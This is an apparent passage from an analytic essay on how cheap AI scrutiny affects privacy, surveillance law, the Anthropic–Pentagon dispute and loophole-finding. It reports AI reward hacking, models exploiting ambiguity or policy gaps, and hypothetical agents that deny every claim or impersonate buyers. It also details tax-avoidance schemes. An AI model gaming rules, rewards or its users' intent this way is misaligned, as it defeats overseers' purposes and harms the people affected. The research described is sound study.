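Challengers can also dispute ballots after the vote. Jefferson Griffin lost a race for a seat on North Carolina's Supreme Court by 734 votes in November 2024 and disputed more than 60,000 ballots, most of them because the voter's registration record seemed to lack a driver's license or Social Security number. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the state to certify his opponent's victory, and Griffin conceded.

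### Court rulings without names

Courts in much of Europe remove people's names before they publish a ruling. Nyffenegger and colleagues worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court to test whether language models could restore the names. Across 7,673 rulings, the models identified one person, and only the court could check the answer. The researchers also tested seven rulings that they had already matched by hand to newspaper articles. No model could name anyone from the ruling alone, but with a search tool and a collection of relevant articles, GPT-4 found at least part of the right name in five of the seven.

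The result for the 7,673 rulings dates from 2023 and is weak evidence of what a current agent could do. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 of the rulings, and it kept answering that the person wasn't in the text, which may reflect caution more than inability. None of the models could search the web. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the study as evidence that the risk was low for well-anonymized rulings, but acknowledged a possible future threat.

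A later test suggests that recovering redacted names depends heavily on what else has been written about the case. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small model guess the redacted text in 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. The model recovered about 7% of direct identifiers, such as names, when it had background material such as court summaries and legal reports. It recovered up to 81.5% when that material included the original judgments. An attacker with the original judgments would have little need for a model, but the gap shows how much protection is lost if an unredacted copy exists somewhere.

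German experiments with human searchers had similar results. In Evert (2025), *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, six people had 35 minutes to identify the people in each of ten local court verdicts, chosen for their many revealing details. They didn't correctly identify a single private individual but gave plenty of wrong answers, including a press report of a similar accident exactly one month off. A few attempts succeeded with more prominent cases from higher courts, mostly because newspapers had covered them.

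None of these tests used a web-searching agent to identify people in court rulings. The closest recent evidence comes from *AgentDoxx* (2026), which extended the earlier attacks on Anthropic's interviews with scientists to all 1,250 interviews, including those with creative professionals and the general workforce. Agents found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to repeated checking. Some correct matches may have failed the checks, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities. Still, most people have published nothing that an agent could match to an interview, and the same is true of most people in rent disputes.

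Sometimes the court simply misses a name. Evert's team trained a system that finds about 99% of direct identifiers in tenancy and traffic cases. If a ruling contains 30 of them and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 30 is

0.99^30 ≈ 74%

About a quarter of rulings would then reveal something. The real share is probably lower, because the mistakes cluster in the same rulings. In heise online's *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert gives the example of a witness called Wiese, the German word for "meadow", whose name the system missed throughout a judgment. She says people make more such mistakes than the system does, and pay less attention as its suggestions improve.

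### Who needs the records to be open

Courts that fear these mistakes may publish less. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that barely 1% of German rulings were published in 2021, which makes it hard for outsiders to see how judges treat similar cases. Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, wants rulings released in a standard machine-readable form, with the date and file number but without the parties' names. That would help researchers and companies, but Nyffenegger's team used file numbers, among other details, to match rulings to newspaper articles.

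Open records are most useful to people who can't afford an investigator. A tenant can find out which company owns their building and whether other tenants have sued it, and a homeowner can check a builder's license before paying a deposit. A local reporter with an AI agent could compare ten years of council contracts with the company register, work that few local papers could have paid for. The law professor Heidi Reamer Anderson, whom Hartzog and Stutzman quote, considers some loss of obscurity "a small price to pay" for transparency.

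Losing this obscurity does not harm everyone equally, though. A large landlord has lawyers and expects scrutiny, while a tenant with one old eviction case may not know that anyone has looked. In an article that Schneier summarizes, the law professor Daniel Solove argues that giving people control over their own data no longer protects them and that the law should hold companies responsible for the harm they cause. His argument fits public records well, since nobody asks tenants for consent before filing an eviction case against them.

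Searchers also find the wrong person. NCLC, a US consumer-law organization, describes Samuel M. Jackson, who allegedly lost a job because a background check attributed to him a rape conviction from 1987, when he was four years old. The conviction belonged to Samuel L. Jackson, a 58-year-old from Virginia who was in prison at the time of the check. US law requires companies that sell background checks to take reasonable steps to make them accurate, and it gives people a way to dispute them. Those duties generally don't apply to an employer who does the search in-house, so applicants whom the employer's agent mistakes for someone else may never learn why they were rejected.

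## How far did the cost of watching people limit the state?

Unlike employers and neighbors, the state can demand private records and can fine or imprison people for what it finds. Constitutions and statutes limit these powers. Staffing also limited them, because the police had to take several officers off other work to follow one person.

### The price of following a car

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost of tracking a person in the United States. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following a driver in secret for days took about five cars, since a single car is easy to notice or lose. A *beeper*, a radio transmitter that agents could follow from a few miles away, cut the team to two people in one car. Agents only had to attach a GPS device and later remove it, and a phone company could report a phone's location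 without any agent leaving the office.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car and a beeper | $105–$113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $0.36–$10 | $240 |
| Location from the phone company | $0.04–$5.21 | $30–$2,800 |

Following someone with five cars for four weeks cost 770 times as much as tracking them with a GPS device. When the Supreme Court ruled on such devices in 2012, the FBI had about 3,000 of them in use. Following 3,000 people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, even before allowing for shifts, and the FBI had 13,785 in 2013.

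Bankston and Soltani wanted the law to make up for limits that disappear in this way, and proposed a rule of thumb for judges. If a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the previous one, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches should apply. Under this rule, tracking someone with a GPS device violates that expectation, but tracking them with a beeper does not. Bankston and Soltani admitted that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They also anticipated the objection that they were punishing the police for being efficient, and replied that they opposed only radical increases in police power without new legal limits.

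The rule works better for a sudden drop in price than for a steady one. At the rate Roodman and Bye measured for AI, the best price each quarter is a bit more than half the previous quarter's. A judge who compared each system only with the one before it would never see a tenfold drop, even though the price falls 13-fold over a year.

### Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie

The Supreme Court has never adopted the tenfold rule, but cost has figured in its reasoning. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days, and all nine justices called this a search. The majority relied on the physical act of attaching the device rather than on cost. Justices considered the expense of older methods in the separate opinions, and in one of these Alito described the greatest protections of privacy as practical. Five justices agreed across those opinions that such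 long monitoring invades privacy, but they didn't say how long is too long.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The government had obtained them from phone companies without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It repeated Alito's point that following someone for a long time had been difficult and costly, and noted that the police could now reconstruct anyone's past movements at the click of a button, without having chosen a suspect beforehand.

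In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court extended this to much shorter periods. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to list every phone that its Location History service had recorded within 150 meters of the building during a one-hour period. Google returned 19 phones without names. The police asked for two hours of movements for nine of them, then for three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

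In June 2026 the Court ruled that the police conduct a search whenever they get a phone's location history from a company, even if it covers only two hours. It sent the question of whether this warrant was valid back to a lower court. The cost of watching people played a smaller part in the ruling than in *Carpenter*. Justice Kagan mentioned in her opinion that the police can now reconstruct movements "with no real effort", but she relied more on how much the data reveal and on the principle that a small search is still a search.

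Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on Chatrie's property rights in his data. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade anyone's privacy when an officer could tail the same man for two hours without a warrant. One possible answer is that the police would have had to know about the robbery in advance to tail the right people. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, tailing 19 people for two hours with five cars each would have cost $10,450, which a police force could afford. Without that knowledge, though, the police would have had to follow everybody to be sure of having the right man's movements on file.

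Geofence warrants let police find out which phones were near a place without having officers watch it, and their use grew quickly. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This protects its users even if the lower court approves the warrant in Chatrie's case.

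### Data that agencies buy

*Chatrie* is about phones. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, list techniques the ruling leaves unsettled, such as license-plate readers, drones that follow people automatically and face recognition at protests. The police can also ask a search company who searched for a particular phrase. Cameras and drones mostly watch public places, where the Court has been more willing to allow tracking. Laperruque and Ringrose doubt that this distinction between public and private places can last, because it would stop the police from tracking people inside a clinic but let them record everyone going in and out.

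Lower courts have started to limit some of these dragnet searches. *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (Cushing, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi upheld a decision to refuse warrants for lists of every phone that had connected to certain towers.

The data that agencies buy is probably the most important gap. Weather apps, games and coupon apps pass a phone's location to advertisers and data brokers. One broker, Venntel, has advertised data on hundreds of millions of devices, and its customers have included the US border and immigration agencies. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that the FBI still buys such data.

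Resch writes in *Surveillance for Sale* that no court appears to have squarely decided whether an agency's purchase of location data is a search. Agencies argue that *Carpenter* covers data the government forces a company to hand over, not data it buys. This argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, since a weather app's user has hardly agreed to share their movements with the police. But an agency doesn't need a judge's approval to buy the data, and nobody tells the people whose data it buys, so few cases reach a court. According to Resch, the agency asks whether it has the budget for the purchase rather than whether it has probable cause.

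A bipartisan group in Congress proposed requiring a warrant for these purchases, but this hasn't become law. Intelligence agencies have at least begun to publish statistics on how much sensitive data they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes their first report, from September 2026, and wants Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement.

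Where the police do need a warrant, getting one may not slow them down much. The law professor Daniel Solove, on his blog TeachPrivacy (2026), cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant requests, with a median review time of three minutes. The protection a warrant gives therefore also depends partly on human attention, though officers still have to write the request and name a crime.

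### Collecting and reading

These court cases are about collecting information. Bankston and Soltani also counted only the cost of learning where someone was, not the time an agent spends studying the results. That omission makes little difference for one suspect, but studying the results for a whole population would cost far more than any police force could pay.

Ordinary software has long been able to sort location points by time and place. AI models can also read messages and describe pictures, which used to require a person. The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) quotes the computer scientist David Bader as saying that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be impractical and is now trivial.

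In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated the cost of watching the whole country through its cameras, which he numbers at 100 million. If one person could watch ten screens at once, watching them all day and night would take about 44 million full-time workers. Patel's alternative is an open-weight model that costs $0.10 per million tokens and processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame.

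There are about 31.5 million seconds in a year, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames, or 3.15 billion tokens. At Patel's price that costs $315, and for 100 million cameras

100,000,000 × $315 ≈ $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. The total changes in direct proportion to the price and to the number of frames.

| Price per million tokens | One frame a minute | One frame every ten seconds | One frame a second |
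|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $53 billion | $315 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| $0.10 | $5.3 billion | $31.5 billion | $315 billion |
| $0.01 | $0.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $31.5 billion |

Even the cheapest column, in which the model processes one frame a minute, would catch most people who walk past many cameras. A pedestrian who passes a camera in 15 seconds has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a processed frame. Over ten such cameras, the chance of appearing in at least one rises to 94%.

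Patel expects the price to fall tenfold a year, which would cut his total to about $300 million in 2028. If the price instead fell 40% a year, the rate Zhu measured for list prices, the total would still be about $11 billion. A government could spend much less by choosing its targets. At $315 per camera, a city with 10,000 cameras could have a model watch all of them for about $3 million a year, and for less if it skipped frames where nothing moved.

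These sums cover only the cost of looking at the pictures. Having the model also write 100 tokens of notes on each frame, at an assumed $0.40 per million tokens, would add almost $13 billion to Patel's total. The government also has no connection to most of the cameras. Many belong to shops and homeowners, and some store their recordings only on site. Officials would need permission, a purchase or a court order to get the pictures, and a network to carry them.

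The model would also make mistakes. At Patel's sampling rate, it would process 864 billion frames a day. If it raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, there would be 864,000 a day, or about 63 for each agent the FBI had in 2013. Acting on a false alarm can be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) describes how police in Arkansas detained at gunpoint a couple with a baby because a plate reader had wrongly flagged their car as stolen.

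Patel's estimate is therefore a reasonable guide to *c*, the cost of scrutiny, but is little help in estimating *a*, the cost of acting on the result. The state still has to pay human officers, prosecutors and judges. But some uses of surveillance need very few of them. An official can look up which civil servants have met a journalist and block their promotions without arresting anyone.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

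In 2026 Anthropic and the US military clashed over this kind of use. According to a discussion published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, the Pentagon had agreed in the summer of 2025 to a contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, that ruled out using the company's models for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, lost the contract and was designated a "supply-chain risk", which Patel says would require companies such as Amazon and Google to keep Anthropic's models out of their work for the Pentagon.

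The government argued that Anthropic's condition was unnecessary because the law already forbids mass surveillance. Patel opposes the designation but accepts a practical argument for refusing such conditions. An army can't rely on a supplier that may decide the army has broken its terms and cut it off, especially when the terms are as vague as "mass surveillance". He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk reserving the right to withdraw Starlink, his satellite internet service, from any war he thinks Congress hasn't authorized. Others consider it undemocratic for a company to set limits on an elected government, an objection that Wiblin describes and rejects.

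The weak point in the government's case is the word "lawful". Agencies buy location data on the theory that this is legal. Patel points out that the National Security Agency once collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law about records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency reasoned that all the records were relevant because some might prove useful later. A promise to obey the law means less if many of the legal limits rest on the assumption that nobody could read so much data.

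OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works there, defended it in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). He thought its conditions and the publicity around them were a chance to make progress. He argued that developers should track the use of AI to collect, analyze or deanonymize people's data on a mass scale, as they track its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he warned that it was too soon to declare victory, because success would depend on the safeguards OpenAI built and its ability to monitor how the military used the model. He also called the possible designation of Anthropic "terrible".

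Barak is right that a contract's wording won't settle much by itself. Somebody has to notice a violation, which is difficult when the customer's work is secret. An AI system that summarizes a thousand messages may be helping with an ordinary investigation or with one small part of a program that covers millions of people.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation and a parallel one made under a different law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The appeals ruling still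 stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

These rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and don't decide whether it may use AI to watch the public. A developer's refusal also has a limited effect. Patel based his $31.5 billion camera estimate on the price of an open-weight model, so the figure would stay the same even if every leading company refused to help. Refusals matter more for work that only the strongest models can do, but Patel expects open models to be able to do that work within a year or two. He still praises Anthropic for helping to establish that democratic governments shouldn't use AI to watch the public.

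### Laws that nobody expected to enforce fully

A state that could watch everyone would see many minor offences, such as driving slightly too fast, paying a babysitter in cash or building a shed without a permit. Legislators knew that the police would notice only a few of these, and often set the penalties accordingly. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* claims that full enforcement of existing law would be oppressive.

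Speeding fines show why he may be right. Suppose the fine is $200 and the police catch one speeding trip in 500, so the expected penalty is 40 cents a trip. Someone who speeds to work and back 250 days a year makes 500 such trips and pays about one fine a year. If cameras caught every trip, the same driver would owe $100,000 a year, a penalty nobody voted for, even though the wording of the law would be unchanged. Legislators would have to cut the fine to 40 cents to keep the expected penalty the same.

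One reply is that partial enforcement is already unjust. Police who can stop only one speeding driver in 500 may choose by race, neighborhood or the look of the car. A law that covers everyone but is enforced only against unpopular people may survive for decades because people with influence never feel its effects. President Grant said in 1869 that he knew of no more effective way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. On this view, cheap surveillance would make the law fairer, and voters would demand better laws if some proved unbearable.

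Better enforcement might also mean less punishment. In an exchange published in August 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a writer named Lehman suggests that having cameras everywhere would reduce the number of people who enter the criminal justice system. Cato replies that the same cameras would record when he leaves home, what he gets delivered and when his children go to school.

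The state couldn't act on every violation it found if each one required police officers and a trial, though both Hammond's worry and Grant's remedy assume that it would. Suppose that 500,000 adults in a city commit a million minor offenses a year, and the courts can handle 20,000 cases. Without surveillance, the police prosecute the offenses they happen to come across. With surveillance, they could still prosecute only 20,000, but they would have a list of all million offenses to choose from. If the offenses are spread at random, about 86% of adults would be on the list at least once, so an official who wanted to punish a critic would usually find an offense to prosecute.

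Judges could ask how the police chose a defendant, but they would need to see the whole list to tell whether the choice was fair. Speeding and parking are different because a machine can identify the car and send the fine by mail. Full enforcement will therefore probably come first for offenses like these, which nearly everyone commits, and Grant's remedy has its best chance there.

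## Which rules last because few people look for loopholes?

A *loophole* is a way to obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Even a state that caught every offense would have no case against people who used loopholes in the law. For example, a flight from Boston to Denver through Chicago sometimes costs less than a flight from Boston to Chicago, so a traveler going to Chicago could buy the ticket to Denver and leave at the connection. This broke no rule until airlines banned it in their terms.

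Rules have gaps because people write them before they know all the cases. Rules also have to rely on things an official can check, such as a date or the country where a company is registered, and these only roughly match what their writers care about. New rules interact with old ones in ways nobody has worked out. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2021) puts the US tax statutes at about 2,600 pages, or about 70,000 with regulations and rulings.

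Most loopholes go unused because finding one takes expert time. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) report in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. They needed at least nine expert hours for each of 36 known tax strategies, just to turn public descriptions into steps that someone could follow. Finding a new strategy takes longer and often fails. Suppose a search costs $200,000 and one in ten succeeds. By the inequality *p* × *v* > *c*, a search pays only for someone who would save more than $2 million. A family with a tax bill of $15,000 will never commission one, but a multinational might, as might an accounting firm that can sell the result to fifty clients. A badly written rule can last for decades because only a few taxpayers can afford to look for the loophole.

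### An Irish company run from Bermuda

From roughly 2000 to 2020, companies such as Google used a scheme known as the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, which needed two Irish companies with a Dutch one between them. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) lists the laws behind it. Suppose a US software company earned $100 million (an invented figure) from customers abroad under the rules of about 2010.

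1. The US parent set up a holding company in Ireland, sold it the foreign rights to the software and had directors run it from Bermuda. Irish law followed an old British court ruling that a company lives where its managers are, so Ireland treated the holding company as Bermudian. Bermuda doesn't tax company profits.
2. An Irish sales company collected the $100 million and paid $95 million of it in royalties for using the software. Royalties are a business expense, so Ireland taxed only the remaining $5 million.
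3. Ireland could have taxed a royalty that went straight to Bermuda. The sales company therefore paid a Dutch company instead, since a European directive exempts royalties between related companies in the EU.
4. The Dutch company kept $1 million and sent $94 million to the holding company. The Netherlands did not then tax outgoing royalties.
5. US law would normally have taxed the parent at once on royalties passing between its foreign subsidiaries. But since 1997 the parent had been able to tick a box on a form and have the other two companies count as part of the holding company. For US purposes the royalties disappeared, and the profits faced US tax only when the parent brought them home.

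| Company | Received | Passed on | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish sales company | $100m | $95m | $5m at 12.5% | $625,000 |
| Dutch company | $95m | $94m | $1m at 25% | $250,000 |
| Irish holding company run from Bermuda | $94m | – | $94m at 0% | $0 |

The total comes to $875,000, less than 1% of the profit. Without the royalties, the sales company would have owed Ireland $12.5 million. Each step was legal and most had ordinary uses, since companies routinely license software and open subsidiaries. Newspapers were printing diagrams of the scheme by 2012. Ireland closed it to new companies in 2015 but let existing users continue until the end of 2020, so it remained in use for eight years after anyone could read how it worked.

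### Searching at machine speed

Schneier's essay compares tax lawyers to hackers, because both search a large body of code for something its writers didn't intend. People have limited time and can keep only a few rules in mind at once. Schneier argued that an AI system without these limits might take in every country's tax code and find dozens, hundreds or thousands of new loopholes. It would also combine rules in ways no lawyer would think to try. Governments developed their ways of dealing with loopholes when only humans were searching for them.

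A legislature that can close 20 loopholes a year would keep up with tax advisers who find 15. If machines found 500 a year, the number still open would grow by 480 every year, even if every legislator wanted to close them. Some fixes are quick. When a US law of December 2017 capped the deduction for property taxes from the following year, homeowners tried to pay their 2018 taxes early to avoid the cap, and the tax authority ruled out most of these payments within days. But it could do that only because existing law allowed it to. Otherwise Congress has to act, and Schneier notes that passing any tax law is slow and contentious.

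In 2021, Schneier's claim that machines would find loopholes in laws was a forecast. His examples came mostly from games and simulations, where the rules are simple and the machine gets its score immediately. He expected the ambiguity of most laws to hold machines back for a while, because somebody would have to translate the laws into a form a computer could use. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, since they can read the law as written.

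In *Shelter Check* (2022), Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek proposed an AI system that would look for tax strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down before anyone used them. They warned that if large accounting or law firms built the system first, the result could be "a huge, silent hit to the treasury". It would be silent because advisers keep their best strategies secret.

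A treasury has good reason to spend more on this search than any firm does, because its *v* is the tax that all taxpayers together would stop paying, not just what one firm's clients would save. But the treasury's list of open loopholes would be dangerous if it leaked. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the US tax authority but published only five.

Fratrič and colleagues built a small prototype. They translated the relevant laws into formal rules and had a program try thousands of company structures that did the same business. If the law had no loopholes, these structures should all have earned about the same after tax. Some earned far more, and those that earned the most relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law. The method can therefore expose a loophole, but people had chosen the laws knowing that they contained one.

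### How well models find gaps

Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models the legal texts, starting facts and goals behind each of the 36 known strategies, and asked for a strategy that would work. A tax expert graded the answers. The researchers also changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy was sure to fail, then asked newer models whether the broken version was at least *viable*, meaning it had a reasonable enough legal basis to help the taxpayer avoid a penalty.

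In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) had lawyers hide serious flaws in real statutes. In one case, the lawyer narrowed some definitions so that the act no longer covered conduct everyone would expect to be illegal. AI models then had to find each flaw and explain why it mattered.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real sets of rules on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. They trained a small open-weight model to score well in simulations of these rules and never asked it to look for loopholes.

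| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | Invent a tax strategy from hand-picked texts | 11 of 36 worked for OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 of 36 for Claude 3.5 |
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | Reject 36 broken strategies | Three newer models called 12, 14 and 20 of them viable |
| Sadler and Sherburn | Find the flaw planted in a statute | 10% for the best of six models, 2% to 7% for the others |
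| Liu and colleagues | Score well under rules with known loopholes | Recall 61%, precision 91% |

The results differ so much partly because the tasks differ. Sadler and Sherburn accepted one answer per statute, while a model in the simulations could try many strategies and match any of several loopholes. Those loopholes were public knowledge, so the model may have read about them before the experiment. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues also made up 20 sets of rules for fictional worlds. The trained model found 52% of the loopholes planted there, but an untrained copy found 61% when it made many attempts, so most of the ability was present before training. A language model simulated the institutions and decided which strategies matched a known loophole. Its decisions matched people's in 93 of 100 cases.

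All the models in the tax and statute tests date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones probably do better. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law. As far as the researchers know, none had been recorded before. They published only those they thought harmless. A list like this shows that gaps exist, but not how many false ones someone had to discard.

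False finds are expensive in law because an expert has to check them. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify* (2026) warns that AI tools can invent legal authorities, and a tax argument that rests on an invented authority fails. Suppose that checking a proposed strategy takes nine hours at $1,000 an hour. If 11 in 36 work, each working strategy costs about $29,500, far less than the $2 million a client would have to save in the earlier example. That estimate is too low, however, because somebody had already picked the right few pages out of 70,000.

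One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a *straddle*, a pair of bets in which one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund whose straddle has one side down $10 million and the other up $10 million. The fund sells the losing side, which gives the taxpayer a $9 million loss. Other investors then put in enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and only $1 million of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The taxpayer reports a net loss of $8 million, although the fund has lost nothing.

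Company policies have gaps too. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the written rules in a test for AI customer-service agents and found 15 gaps in an airline's policy and two in a shop's. The airline didn't allow changes to its cheapest tickets but let any customer upgrade, and its policy didn't cover customers who upgraded and then changed the flight. When customers made such requests, GPT-5 most often tried workarounds, while Kimi K2 tended to refuse. The shop's two gaps caused no trouble because its software blocked any second change to an order. A badly worded rule can still work if software fully enforces it, but Cao suspects that complicated rules like the airline's are too hard to build into software.

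### Scoring programs and judges

In *reward hacking*, a model in training earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. Schneier describes a programmer who rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not setting off its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back.

Tax shelters come about in much the same way. Somebody wants a result and writes down something measurable that usually goes with it, and a searcher then finds a way to meet the measure without producing the result. Fixing only the wording doesn't help much with either. Liu and colleagues added a new rule against each exploit their model found, and continued for ten times as long on five of the rule sets. In the drug-patent and credit-card simulations, the model kept the same underlying trick and adapted its plans to the new wording.

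Language models are closer to a tax lawyer, who usually knows what the legislature wanted, than to a vacuum cleaner, which has no information about its owner's wishes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tested models on ambiguous user requests that conflicted with the models' own goals, such as keeping as many gold rings as possible. Some models chose the reading that let them comply and keep more rings, which required recognizing the ambiguity.

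The larger difference is that a judge deciding whether a trick worked can consider what the rule is for, while a program that counts bumper hits will reward driving backwards every time. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman wanted to take some shares out of her company without paying the tax on a dividend. She had it transfer them to a new company, which did no other business and dissolved within days, leaving her with the shares. This met the statute's definition of a tax-free reorganization, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the statute was meant for real business reorganizations.

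Courts and legislatures have since built *anti-avoidance doctrines* on this idea. Under the US economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Britain has had a general rule against abusive tax arrangements since 2013. Unlike a list of banned schemes, such rules can defeat loopholes that nobody has found yet.

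These doctrines have limits. The Double Irish ended because Ireland changed its law, not because a court ruled against it. The companies and contracts were real, and the scheme relied on gaps between several countries' laws, which had different purposes. Judges also tend to read criminal statutes narrowly, so that people can know in advance what is forbidden. If courts always looked to a law's purpose, honest taxpayers would find it harder to predict what they owe.

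Schneier now wants to judge AI agents more as a court would, by what a reasonable person would have taken a request to mean. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, propose measuring the gap between that meaning and what the agent did. Like the genie in a folk tale, an agent may grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a follow-up, gives the example of an AI agent at an insurer that clears a backlog of claims by denying them all. An agent might also do what the user wanted but harm others, for instance by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. To test for this, researchers would give agents tasks with tempting shortcuts in a sealed-off copy of a real system. They would weight each failure by the harm it would do, and also count finished work, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

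This test is only a design and has no results yet, and people would have to decide what is reasonable in each case. It would catch an agent that used a dubious tax scheme when its user had only asked for help with a form. It would do little about a user who asks for a loophole and gets one, because the coefficient measures obedience to the user's intent, not the legislature's. Training models to respect the purpose of a rule, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests, would be a separate task.

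### Getting away with it

Critics of Schneier's forecast can point out that after a loophole is found, its user still has to get it past auditors, perhaps a judge, and sometimes the newspapers. For example, an expert gave the straddle strategy the highest grade, but *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), by the same researchers, calls it "probably a loser in court" and says that the taxpayer would likely have to report it to the tax authority.

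A strategy that would lose in court can still be worth trying, though. Suppose one saves $1 million in tax and costs $100,000 to set up. If the taxpayer is audited, the dispute costs another $300,000, and nine times in ten the taxpayer has to pay the $1 million after all, plus a 40% penalty. An audit then costs $1,560,000 on average. If *q* is the chance of an audit, the expected gain is

$900,000 − *q* × $1,560,000

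This is positive unless *q* is above about 58%. Anti-avoidance doctrine therefore also depends on attention, because a judge can reject only the schemes that an auditor has noticed. That is a good argument for making AI-found strategies reportable, which *Shelter Check* also suggests. If reporting a scheme made an audit certain, the same taxpayer would expect to lose $660,000. However, it would be difficult to prove that a scheme came from an AI system.

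Reputation restrains large companies more than it restrains anyone else, and cheap search makes loopholes available to people with little reputation to lose. Tests on tax law provide little evidence about small claims like theirs, so this is an argument with invented figures. Suppose a gap in the rules for a heating subsidy lets a household claim an extra $300 by listing a spare room as a separate apartment. No lawyer would have looked for this gap for one family. An AI agent that fills in the family's forms might find it for a few cents, and other agents would find it too. If two million households used it, the subsidy would cost an extra $600 million a year. Checking every claim would cost $400 million if each took $200 of officials' time. The legislators probably never considered this possibility, just as they set many fines assuming that the police would catch few offenders.

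One amendment would stop all two million claims, but it would be cheaper to find the gap before the subsidy began. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) proposes checking bills while people are drafting them. A language model would translate the text into formal logic, and an ordinary program would then look for contradictions. This would catch rules that conflict, but it would miss the gap in the subsidy rule, which doesn't contradict anything. To find that gap, somebody would have to ask what a family could gain by following the rule exactly, and ask the same about all the rules already in force.

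## What did the effort of writing protect?

Until recently, every form, letter and email took time to write, which protected people and institutions in two ways. Criminals seldom spent hours on a message to one ordinary person, because few people have enough money to make it worthwhile. Courts, employers and scientific conferences could promise to read whatever arrived, because people rarely wrote something long and detailed without a good reason.

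### Why scam emails were so crude

In a well-known scam, a stranger who claims to be a Nigerian official offers a share of a fortune to anyone who first pays some fees. Most people recognize the story at once, but the Microsoft researcher Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that the silly story helps the scammer.

Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that can take hours. Many people who reply get suspicious before they pay. In Herley's terms, these people are the scammer's false positives. An obviously fake email filters them out before they reply, as Daniel Simons explains in WNYC Studios' *Why Nigerian Email Scams Work*. The table uses invented figures to compare two versions of the scam.

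| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
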